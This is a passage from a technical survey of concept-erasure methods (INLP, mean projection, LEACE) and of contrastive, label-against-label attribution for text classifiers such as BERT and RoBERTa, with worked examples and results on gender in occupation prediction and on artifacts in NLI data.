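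For a two-valued concept, mean projection and LEACE both move each text along the direction of the difference between the two groups' averages, but by different amounts. Suppose the overall average is (0, 0), the groups differ only in the first coordinate, and both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Mean projection moves a text at (1, 2) to (0, 2). LEACE leaves it at (1, 2), because the second coordinate linearly predicts a first coordinate of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The average squared change over all texts is 1 for mean projection and 0.75 for LEACE.

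LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued concept. For part of speech, which had 18 labels, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced the rank of BERT's representations (the number of independent directions in them) by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank by 360, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech.

Both guarantees hold for the data used to fit the eraser but may not hold for new texts, and they concern loss rather than accuracy. For example, if 100 men's biographies are at 0 on some coordinate, 99 women's are at 1 and one woman's is at −99, both averages are 0, so there is nothing to erase. Yet a cut-off at 0.5 still predicts gender correctly for 199 of the 200. A classifier trained in the usual way would not find that cut-off because the outlier would add too much to its loss. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn about outliers for this reason,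 although mean projection worked well on their real data.

### Two controls

Almost any damage to a representation makes a model less accurate, so a drop in accuracy after erasing a concept is weak evidence by itself that the model uses the concept. Elazar and colleagues added two controls, one of which was to remove as many random directions as they had removed to erase the concept. If this lowers accuracy as much as erasing the concept does, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the concept.

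The second control tests whether the eraser removed only the concept. The researchers attached a vector of 32 learned numbers to each erased representation, with a different vector for each true value of the concept, and retrained the output layer. If accuracy fell only because the concept was lost, restoring the concept's true value should recover that accuracy. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, higher than the original 94.1%. For dependency labels, it rose from 7.1% to only 73.8%, so the eraser had also removed other useful information.

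However, restoration is a lenient test because the retrained layer can learn to compensate for damage unrelated to the concept, judging by the 97.3%. A failure to recover is therefore more informative than a recovery.

### How the choice of eraser changes the result

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments with all three erasers. They tested word prediction in BERT, not a text classifier, and report a single run. In the version shown here, the input included the word BERT had to output, which is why its accuracy was 94.12% before any erasure.

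| Concept | Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) | After restoring labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 | 87.06 |
| Dependency label | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 96.75 |
| Dependency label | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 96.58 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 92.23 |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 96.81 |
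| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 96.83 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 96.56 |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 96.80 |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 | 96.79 |

With INLP, erasing dependency labels reduced accuracy less than removing random directions did, so the experiment could not show that BERT used the labels. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal did almost nothing and erasing the concept clearly reduced accuracy. The same pattern appeared when the word was hidden. Erasing dependency labels with mean projection then reduced accuracy from 56.98% to 44.61%, while random removal reduced it to 56.70%.

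The random control probably scored 4.67% because it deleted BERT's entire representation, leaving it giving the same answer for every word. The representation has only 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions should cover all of them. Elazar and colleagues got the same 4.67% when they removed 820 directions in the hidden-word version. INLP's directions overlap more. In the hidden-word version of the new experiments, removing 738 of them reduced the rank by only 425. The control therefore matched INLP in the number of directions but not in the amount of damage, and a fairer control would match the rank. INLP still performs badly, since 8.74% is not far above what BERT scores with no information.

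Results from all three erasers indicate that BERT uses coarse part of speech, but the size of the effect varies. Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. In the original experiment, which also used INLP, it fell by 32. The layer where a concept seems to matter most can also depend on the eraser. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, the largest effect was at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP. An effect size from amnesic probing therefore means little unless the researcher names the eraser, and the effects of two concepts are comparable only if the same eraser removed both.

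Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from every layer of several language models, fitting LEACE to each layer after erasing the layers before it. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's dependence on part of speech. But even LEACE may damage other information when applied to every layer. The loss of Pythia 12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A model that ignored context and used only word frequencies would get 2.66, so missing grammatical information can't easily explain a result this bad.

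### Correlated concepts disappear too

A more precise erasure method does not help if it targets the wrong features. In a text classifier's training data, the concept often correlates with the label, as gender does with nursing. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained to detect the concept may then rely partly on features of the label, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. The probe uses the extra features because they increase the distance between its decision boundary and the examples closest to it.

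Suppose the first coordinate of a representation encodes occupation and the second encodes gender, and a fair classifier predicts "nurse" whenever the first coordinate is positive. A gender probe would ideally point along (0, 1), but the correlation between occupation and gender tilts it to (0.6, 0.8). Erasing the probe's direction moves two nurses, a woman at (1, 2) and a man at (1, −2), to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The classifier now misclassifies the woman but still classifies the man correctly, so the erasure has made it unfair. Someone running an amnesic experiment would wrongly take the change in output as evidence that the original classifier used gender.

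Kumar and colleagues found this failure in practice. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on data in which the concept had only one value, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it, and then applied INLP. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data given to INLP, accuracy eventually fell to random guessing. In two tasks with tweets, it fell below 60%.

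The random-removal control would not expose this error, because random directions rarely coincide with the few that the task needs. Restoring the concept's true values might not expose it either, since a strongly correlated concept is good evidence for the label. Kumar and colleagues recommend a more direct check: running the eraser on a classifier known not to use the concept and seeing whether its output stays the same.

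Their experiments tested INLP, but mean projection and LEACE have a related problem. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that it is unavoidable whenever a two-valued concept and a two-valued label are associated. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are physicians, with the shares reversed for men. Suppose also that after erasure women and men in the same occupation have the same average representation, $m_N$ for nurses and $m_P$ for physicians. The difference between the averages for all women and all men is then

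$$(0.8\, m_N + 0.2\, m_P) - (0.2\, m_N + 0.8\, m_P) = 0.6\,(m_N - m_P)$$

Erasing gender over the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero, so $m_N = m_P$. Then no linear classifier can learn to tell nurses from physicians. An eraser that works on the whole dataset must therefore either destroy this distinction or leave gender readable in at least one of the two professions.

A version of LEACE proposed by He and colleagues removes the differences between the groups within each label but keeps the association between concept and label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with ordinary LEACE. They designed it for privacy and tested it only on images, but it also seems better suited to attribution than ordinary LEACE, because it targets what gender adds among people with the same occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues had already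 suggested something similar for INLP, training each round's classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession.

### Traces that linear erasure leaves behind

All three methods hide a concept only from linear classifiers. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after INLP. A small neural network still reached 85.0% after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection.

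If a researcher erases a concept at an early layer, the nonlinear layers above can use the remaining traces to rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn and trained new probes on the later layers. The probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 percentage points lower than without erasure. The output may therefore change little after early erasure even if the model uses the concept, because later layers have recovered it.

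When a concept is erased at the last layer, only a linear output layer follows. If LEACE erases gender there, every linear score, including the margin of "nurse" over "physician", has the same average for women's and men's biographies in the data used for fitting. The predicted labels can still differ between the two groups. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved that a two-label classifier's predictions reveal little about an erased two-valued concept under certain assumptions, such as that both values are equally common, but this guarantee fails with more labels.

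Linear erasure can leave gender recoverable from a classifier's predicted labels. Suppose women's biographies cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's around (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. But a classifier with four labels can assign a different label to each cluster, so the predicted label reveals the gender. In an experiment on real biographies, classifiers with four to eight labels could recover almost all the gender information after linear erasure. These classifiers were trained specifically to reveal gender, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary occupation classifier would reveal.

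Nonlinear erasers exist, but none has a comparable guarantee. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and uses its gradients to choose the projection. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted against one kind of nonlinear classifier generalise poorly to others. They conjecture that hiding a concept from every kind of nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation is infeasible unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

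### What a null result means, and which way an effect points

Erasing a concept perfectly can have no measurable effect even when the model uses that concept. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes nothing. The result also depends on the layer. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer had not reduced its accuracy, but accuracy did fall when Elazar and colleagues erased them from earlier layers with the word hidden. For the start of a phrase, the effect was largest at layers 5 and 7, though still modest. For the end, it was largest at layer 6. A claim that a classifier ignores a concept should therefore be based on erasing it at several layers.

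The effect can also vary greatly between outputs. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, erasing coarse part of speech reduced its accuracy from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. A text classifier may depend on a concept just as unevenly, so researchers should report the effect for each label as well as overall.

Finally, we can't tell from a drop in accuracy whether the concept's presence or its absence helped the classifier. Take a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Suppose texts with negation have a component of 1 along the negation direction, texts without it have −1, and each unit adds 0.5 to the margin of "contradiction" over "entailment". Erasing negation lowers that margin by 0.5 in the first group and raises it by 0.5 in the second. Accuracy may fall because the classifier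 mislabels some contradictions without the evidence that negation was present, or some entailments without the evidence that it was absent.

Reporting the change in the margin separately for texts with and without the concept recovers the sign of the concept's effect. It still doesn't measure the effect of adding negation to a text that has none, because erasure moves the text only to a point between the two groups. With a linear output layer, moving it all the way to the other group would change the margin by twice as much, 1.0 in this example. If nonlinear layers follow the representation, the researcher has to make the full move and measure the result.

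## How can a concept's influence be measured for one label against another?

In Nancy's invented example, removing gender changed the margin of "nurse" over "physician" but not its margin over "accountant". Jacovi and colleagues built a method to measure such differences. It compares the predicted label (the fact) with one alternative label (the foil) at a time, before and after an intervention, and works for any neural classifier that ends in a linear layer.

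### The direction between two labels

Let $w_a$ be the weights of the fact and $w_b$ the weights of the foil. Their difference is a direction in the space of representations:

$$u = w_a - w_b$$

The margin is $z_a - z_b = u \cdot h$, so the classifier prefers the fact to the foil exactly when $u \cdot h$ is positive. Moving the representation at right angles to $u$ changes both logits by the same amount and cannot affect this comparison. Jacovi and colleagues discard everything at right angles to $u$ by projecting the representation onto it:

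$$C(h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

The projection leaves the margin unchanged:

$$u \cdot C(h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{u \cdot u}\,(u \cdot u) = u \cdot h$$

### The pairwise effect

To measure a concept's influence, Jacovi and colleagues remove the concept, which changes the probabilities from $p$ to $q$. They then compare the fact's share of the two labels' combined probability before and after:

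$$\delta = \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b} - \frac{q_a}{q_a + q_b}$$

The pairwise effect is how much the fact's share, measured against the foil, drops when the concept is removed. A positive effect means that removing the concept weakened the fact against the foil. When the fact is the predicted label, its share starts at 0.5 or more, so the effect can come close to 1 but cannot fall below −0.5.

Softmax divides both labels' terms by the same sum, which cancels in the share:

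$$\frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a} + e^{z_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_a - z_b)}}$$

The projection doesn't change the pairwise effect, because the share depends only on the margin, which the projection preserves. Jacovi and colleagues present the projection as an additional intervention that selects the contrastive causes, but for this measure choosing the two labels is enough.

Jacovi and colleagues remove the concept first and then project, and this order matters. If they projected first and then erased a single concept direction, the margin would shrink by the same proportion (the squared cosine of the angle between $u$ and the concept direction) however strongly the text showed the concept.

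Used alone, the projection changes the logits of all the other labels. The size of the resulting change in the full set of probabilities indicates how much the prediction relied on features that do not separate the fact from the foil.

### A worked example

Suppose a representation has two axes, legal work and male-coded language. The weights are (2, 1) for "attorney", (2, −1) for "paralegal" and (−1, 1) for "surgeon". A biography represented as (1, 0.5) then has logits of 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Erasing male-coded language sets the second coordinate to zero, and the logits become 2, 2 and −1.

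| Comparison | $u$ | Margin before | Margin after | Share before | Share after | Pairwise effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney against paralegal | (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| Attorney against surgeon | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0 |
| Paralegal against surgeon | (3, −2) | 2 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.953 | −0.072 |

Male-coded language supports both "attorney" and "surgeon" against "paralegal". It raises the "attorney" and "surgeon" logits equally, so it has no effect on "attorney" against "surgeon".

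Projecting the original representation onto the first $u$ gives (0, 0.5). The margin of "attorney" over "paralegal" is still 1, but the logit of "surgeon" rises from −0.5 to 0.5, equal to that of "attorney". The classifier had ruled out "surgeon" because of the legal work, which doesn't distinguish an attorney from a paralegal.

### Contributions to margins add up

Call the amount by which a margin falls when a concept is removed the concept's contribution to that margin. For any three labels,

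$$z_a - z_c = (z_a - z_b) + (z_b - z_c)$$

This holds before and after the removal, so it also holds for the difference. A concept's contribution for $a$ against $c$ is its contribution for $a$ against $b$ plus its contribution for $b$ against $c$. In the example, male-coded language contributes 1 to "attorney" against "paralegal" and −1 to "paralegal" against "surgeon", so it contributes 0 to "attorney" against "surgeon". A classifier with 27 occupations has 351 pairs of labels, but the contributions for 26 of them determine the rest.

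Pairwise effects do not add up in this way, because the share flattens out as the margin grows. The effects 0.231 and −0.072 sum to 0.159, not 0. A contribution of 1 produces a pairwise effect of 0.231 when the margin goes from 1 to 0, but only 0.004 when it goes from 6 to 5. A small pairwise effect can therefore mean that the concept hardly separates the two labels, or that the foil scores far below the label with or without the concept. Reporting the contribution next to the pairwise effect would distinguish these cases.

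The addition rule also requires every comparison to use the same texts. If an analyst averages each comparison over the texts that received the fact as their label, "attorney against paralegal" and "paralegal against attorney" are averaged over different biographies. The two averages then need not be negatives of each other, and both can be positive.

### Recovering the sign

A second biography, with the representation (1, −0.5), describes as much legal work as the first but uses female-coded language. The classifier labels it "paralegal" with a margin of 1 over "attorney". Erasing the second axis reduces this margin to 0, so the pairwise effect is 0.231, the same as for the first biography. Gender supported the prediction in both cases, but the pairwise effect does not indicate which gender supports which label.

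Jacovi and colleagues get this information from the cosine between $u$ and the concept direction $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$$

If $v$ has length one, $u \cdot v$ is the derivative of the margin along the concept direction, so increasing the concept favours the fact over the foil when the cosine is positive. For example, if $v$ points towards male-coded language, the cosine is 1 for "attorney" against "paralegal" and −1 when the labels are swapped. It is 0 for "attorney" against "surgeon" and −0.55 for "paralegal" against "surgeon".

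Erasure multiplies this derivative by the text's component along $v$. That component is positive for some texts and negative for others, so erasure alone does not give the derivative's sign.

The cosine works best with a binary concept and either mean projection or LEACE, because the sign and size of the effect then refer to the same direction. Jacovi and colleagues used INLP, and one vector may not represent all the directions it removes. Masking words avoids this problem because the analyst knows what the text contained before the change.

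### Ranking concepts and ranking foils

The pairwise effect can be used to rank concepts for a fixed pair of labels. For "attorney" against "paralegal" in the first biography, male-coded language ranks first with an effect of 0.231, and legal work has no effect. Against "surgeon", legal work ranks first, since erasing it reduces the share of "attorney" from 0.953 to 0.5, an effect of 0.453, while male-coded language has no effect. For debugging, Jacovi and colleagues take a wrong prediction as the fact and the correct label as the foil, so the highest-ranked concepts are the evidence that misled the classifier.

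The other use is to rank the foils for a fixed concept. When the concept is male-coded language and the fact is "attorney", the foil "paralegal" ranks above "surgeon". In a classifier with many labels, an auditor can use such a ranking to decide where to look for the influence of gender.

Ranking foils is safer than ranking concepts, because every comparison uses the same erasure. Ranking concepts compares different erasures, so one concept may score higher than another just because erasing it removes 40 directions instead of one, which damages the representation more. Applying the random-removal control from amnesic probing to each pair of labels would help with this problem.

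### A check with planted words

Jacovi and colleagues tested the measure on a classifier for which they knew part of the answer. They used MultiNLI, a dataset in which each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label is entailment, contradiction or neutral. They put "Indeed," in front of every hypothesis labelled entailment and "Though," in front of all the others. The first word then identifies entailment perfectly but doesn't help separate contradiction from neutral. They also made two more versions, one in which the added words identified contradiction and one in which they identified neutral.

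Jacovi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each version, masking the planted word in 10% of the training examples so that the classifiers would be familiar with masked text. All three classifiers reached more than 97% accuracy, which suggests that they relied on the planted words. The researchers then masked each word of a hypothesis in turn and ranked the words by pairwise effect. The planted word should rank first when the marked label is the fact or the foil, but not when the other two labels are compared.

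On a random sample of 1,000 examples, the ranking met this expectation 98.45% of the time with entailment as the marked label, 96.9% with contradiction and 96.1% with neutral. Ranking foils also worked. When the fact was one of the unmarked labels, masking the planted word had an average effect of 0.017 to 0.106 with the marked label as the foil, and 0.002 to 0.007 with the remaining label as the foil.

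The comparison between the two unmarked labels is the most demanding part of this check. A measure without a foil would probably highlight the planted word there too, since that word rules out the marked label. However, its requirement is lenient, because highlighting any other word in the hypothesis counts as a success. The reported percentages also combine both kinds of comparison.

In the foil ranking, masking a word that gives the answer away changed the share by as little as 0.017, presumably because the classifier could still work out the label from the rest of the text. A small pairwise effect therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores what was removed. Jacovi and colleagues masked words in this check and did not erase concepts from the representation, so the check supports the comparison of shares but not the accuracy of the erasure.

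### Splitting the margin among concepts

The pairwise effect treats one concept at a time. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the whole margin among a set of concepts. They extract the concepts automatically with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each representation as a sum of concept vectors $v_i$ with strengths $s_i$, none of them negative:

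$$h \approx \sum_i s_i v_i$$

They then treat the margin $M$ as a function of the strengths and apply integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from a baseline, here a representation with no concepts at all, moves in a straight line to the actual strengths, and adds up the gradient along the way:

$$\text{CCI}_i = s_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\alpha s)}{\partial s_i}\, d\alpha$$

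The concepts' scores add up to the margin minus the margin at the baseline. A positive score means the concept supports the fact against the foil, and a negative score means it supports the foil.

When a linear output layer follows directly, the gradient is constant and the integral disappears:

$$\text{CCI}_i = s_i\,(u \cdot v_i)$$

The score is again a derivative multiplied by a strength, so it equals the drop in the reconstructed margin when the analyst sets that concept's strength to zero. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, proved that integrated gradients and three other methods rank concepts optimally at this layer, meaning that removing concepts in the ranked order lowers the label's logit as fast as any order could. The same argument applies to a margin, which is also linear. One of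 the other three methods multiplies the gradient by the strength, and *ConSim* (2025), an evaluation of concept-based explanations, uses it for its simplicity.

Visser and colleagues also split each score into two parts. $P_i$ is the concept's contribution to the fact's logit, or how much the concept supports the fact. $Q_i$ is the negative of the concept's contribution to the foil's logit, or how much it suppresses the foil. For the first biography, with the two axes as concepts, the parts are:

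| Comparison | Concept | Support for the fact ($P$) | Suppression of the foil ($Q$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney against paralegal | Legal work | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Attorney against paralegal | Male-coded language | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attorney against surgeon | Legal work | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attorney against surgeon | Male-coded language | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Legal work is strong evidence for both "attorney" and "paralegal", so its effects on the two labels cancel when they are compared. The total alone cannot distinguish this shared evidence from a concept that affects neither label. When "attorney" is compared with "surgeon", legal work supports "attorney" (the fact) and suppresses "surgeon" (the foil).

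This split is less well defined than the total. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every label's weights changes $P$ and $Q$ without changing any probability. Subtracting (2, 0) from all three weight vectors in the example gives an equivalent classifier in which legal work has a $P$ of 0 and a $Q$ of 3 for "attorney" against "surgeon". First subtracting the average weight vector from every label's weights would make the split unique, and $P$ would then measure support relative to the average label.

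### Results on images

Visser and colleagues tested contrastive concept importance only on images, using ResNet50, ImageNet and ten concepts per class. In their main example, the fact is "beagle" and the foil is "English foxhound". One of the beagle concepts had a strongly negative score, meaning it favoured "English foxhound", which a ranking for "beagle" alone would not have shown. Several other concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled. Against "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses with "beagle" less often, more of the same ten concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

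In a test on 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts from the network's representation moved the margin between the fact (the class being explained) and the foil (the alternative) in the predicted direction by more than removing random concepts did. The contrastive ranking's advantage over an ordinary ranking for the fact alone was clearest for concepts that oppose the fact. That seems reasonable, since a concept that supports a class in general will often also support it against a particular foil.

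The scores divide the margin of the approximated representation, not the real one, and Visser and colleagues warn against relying on their exact size. The approximation could matter most for similar labels, because the factorisation is fitted to reproduce the representation well overall and may leave out the small difference between them. Another of their experiments also suggests a problem with similar labels. When they changed the top two concepts for "beagle" against "English foxhound", the contrast between dogs and everything else also changed considerably, so these concepts were partly about dogs in general. The concepts became more specific to the comparison as the foil became more distant from the fact.

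### What a text version would need

The formula isn't specific to images, but the factorisation requires representations without negative numbers. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) met this requirement for RoBERTa by adding a step to the classification head that replaces negative values with zero, then fine-tuning the model. They factorised the representations of sentences or whole reviews and named the resulting concepts by hand. Their importance score measures how much of the output's variance a concept accounts for, so it has no sign and no foil. A text version of contrastive concept importance could keep their concepts and divide the margin among them instead. But an auditor of a classifier already in use would have to modify it first, and would then be explaining a slightly different classifier.

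Measuring influence for one label against another would also need one set of concepts for all labels. Visser and colleagues extract a separate set for each label, so the explanation for "attorney" against "paralegal" could depend on which label's concepts are used. They suggest sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) trains one on the classification dataset, with all labels together, and this kind doesn't need non-negative representations. The paper measures a concept's influence by how often removing it changes the predicted label, or by the total change in the label probabilities, again without comparing one label against a chosen alternative.

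*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) comes closer to comparing labels. For each concept, its tool shows which labels the classifier confuses with each other on texts that contain the concept. This is a correlation, not the result of an intervention, but it could help an analyst choose which pairs of labels to test.

An alternative is to search from the start for concepts that separate two particular classes. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) train a linear classifier to distinguish an image network's representations of the two classes, then factorise the representations on one side of the boundary. When they assembled picture fragments to illustrate "Alaskan malamute" alone, the network classified the result as a Siberian husky. When they chose fragments to contrast "Alaskan malamute"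 with "Siberian husky", the network predicted the right label with 81% confidence. At the last layer, however, the weights of the classifier being explained already provide the direction $u$. A newly trained linear classifier may also pick up differences that the original classifier doesn't use.

### Sets of concepts

A prediction may stay the same when any single concept is removed and change only when several are removed together. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore search for minimal sets of concepts, meaning sets from which no concept can be dropped without losing the effect. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that is enough to keep the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For some correctly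 classified pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the label, while erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed it.

"Contrastive" has a weaker meaning here than in the work of Jacovi and colleagues, because the prediction only has to change to some other label, not to a named foil. A named foil is easy to include if the concepts' contributions are additive, as they are for contrastive concept importance at a linear output layer. The analyst removes concepts in order of contribution, largest first, until their total exceeds the margin between the fact and the foil. This gives the smallest set whose removal puts the foil above the fact.

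Canizales and colleagues instead have to search a very large number of combinations. To make this feasible, they assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction. They report evidence that this holds for their image models, but the assumption can fail when a concept opposes the fact, and finding such concepts is one of the main reasons to compare labels.

The search also returns many explanations per image, and which ones exist depends heavily on the eraser. For correctly classified cars in one network, the same search found on average about 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with one eraser, 56 with another and 167 with LEACE. Canizales and colleagues deal with this by counting which sets recur across many images, but any single set is still only one of many possible explanations.

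### Several foils and earlier layers

The pairwise effect handles one foil at a time, but someone may want to know why the classifier chose "attorney" over all the other labels. Jacovi and colleagues leave this to future work. Visser and colleagues combine the logits of a group of classes into one score for their comparison of dogs with everything else, and the same formula can represent all the foils together:

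$$z_a - \log \sum_{k \neq a} e^{z_k} = \log \frac{p_a}{1 - p_a}$$

In the worked example, erasing male-coded language reduces this combined margin from 0.87 to −0.05. Nearly all of the change comes from "paralegal", because the combined score gives most weight to the strongest competitor. The combined margin is not linear in the representation, so integrated gradients would no longer reduce to a product of two numbers.

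Jacovi and colleagues also erase concepts only at the last layer, which can miss a concept that earlier layers used. They had this problem with negation, where erasure was inconclusive, so they rewrote the texts by hand. This limit affects $u$ and the projection more than the pairwise effect, which needs only the output probabilities. An analyst can erase a concept at any layer, run the rest of the network and compare the shares. To recover the sign, the analyst can replace $u$ with the gradient of the margin at that layer, although this gradient varies from text to text.

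### Who chooses the foil?

A classifier with 27 labels has 26 possible foils for every prediction, and the result can depend on which one is chosen. If an auditor of the invented classifier compares "attorney" only with "surgeon", male-coded language appears to have no influence. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that choosing the foil is not trivial. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* suggests asking the person who wants the explanation, but notes that this is sometimes impossible, in which case the foil has to be inferred.

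*Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) studied how people make this inference. About 200 participants read 15 short scenarios. One group was told what happened, for example that Sally had opened a window, and chose which alternative (the foil) someone asking why she did so had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what could happen next).

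The obvious default for the foil, the label to compare against, is the label with the second-highest probability, but a reader may have expected a different one. Language models don't yet seem dependable at guessing the reader's foil either. Besch and Gerstenberg tested four models on 15 scenarios, and the best matched people's most common choice in 12, while GPT-5.2 matched it in 10. They recommend stating the foil explicitly.

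*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) predicts the foil from data. In a task about recommending physical exercises, the researchers fitted a model to people's unaided answers and used the most likely wrong answer as the foil. A similar model for text classification would need people's own labels for a sample of the texts.

An audit can also let readers choose the foil. Since contributions to margins add up, the audit only has to publish the concept's contribution to each label's logit, and readers can subtract the foil's contribution from the fact's. In the worked example, the contributions are 0.5 for "attorney", 0.5 for "surgeon" and −0.5 for "paralegal".

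## What did label-against-label analysis find in inference and occupation classifiers?

Jacovi and colleagues measured the pairwise effect in two classifiers, each a RoBERTa-large model they fine-tuned for a single task. The pairwise effect is the drop in the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil. One classifier performs natural language inference, labelling each pair of premise and hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They trained it on MultiNLI, whose premises come from many genres, and it correctly labels 90.1% of examples from genres not in its training data.

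The other classifier predicts occupations from the biographies in BIOS, which De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, and its test accuracy is 87.52%. BIOS has 28 occupations, but Jacovi and colleagues dropped "model" because many biographies with that label were mislabeled, including one that described an actor as a model vegetarian.

### Shortcuts in inference data

For MultiNLI and an earlier dataset, SNLI, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis that had to be true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that had to be false (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' writing habits reveal the labels. For entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses they added a purpose or a cause,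 and for contradictions they often added a negation. For example, one SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. The neutral hypothesis says she does this to provide for her family, and the contradiction says she is not taking money for the sticks.

A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns that make this possible annotation artifacts. They also tested three full inference models separately on the examples this classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This suggests that the models relied on artifacts, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons. These results don't show which labels an artifact helps to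 tell apart.

Jacovi and colleagues studied three such concepts. The table shows how many MultiNLI examples contain each one and how their classifier labelled those examples.

| Concept | Examples with the concept | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 5.7% | 64.4% | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Hypothesis-only cues | 52.3% | 49.1% | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 14.8% | 21.6% | 60.7% | 17.7% |

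They then measured these pairwise effects:

| Concept | Intervention | Fact | Foil | Pairwise effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Erasure | Entailment | Neutral | 0.433 |
| Word overlap | Erasure | Entailment | Contradiction | 0.006 |
| Hypothesis-only cues, MultiNLI | Erasure | Entailment | Neutral | −0.031 |
| Hypothesis-only cues, MultiNLI | Erasure | Entailment | Contradiction | −0.005 |
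| Hypothesis-only cues, SNLI | Erasure | Entailment | Neutral | 0.463 |
| Hypothesis-only cues, SNLI | Erasure | Entailment | Contradiction | 0.505 |
| Negation | Rewritten text | Contradiction | Entailment | 0.195 |
| Negation | Rewritten text | Contradiction | Neutral | 0.051 |

### Word overlap

An example has the overlap concept if every content word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, in any order. According to the table, overlap strongly supports entailment against neutral but hardly affects entailment against contradiction. This makes sense because a hypothesis with no new words rarely adds information missing from the premise, but it can still be false, as when the premise is "The dog chased the cat" and the hypothesis is "The cat chased the dog".

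Newer data show the same ordering. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested a rule that guesses entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle and neutral for the lowest. The rule was right for 56.95% of the unfiltered examples and 39.66% of a hard, filtered subset.

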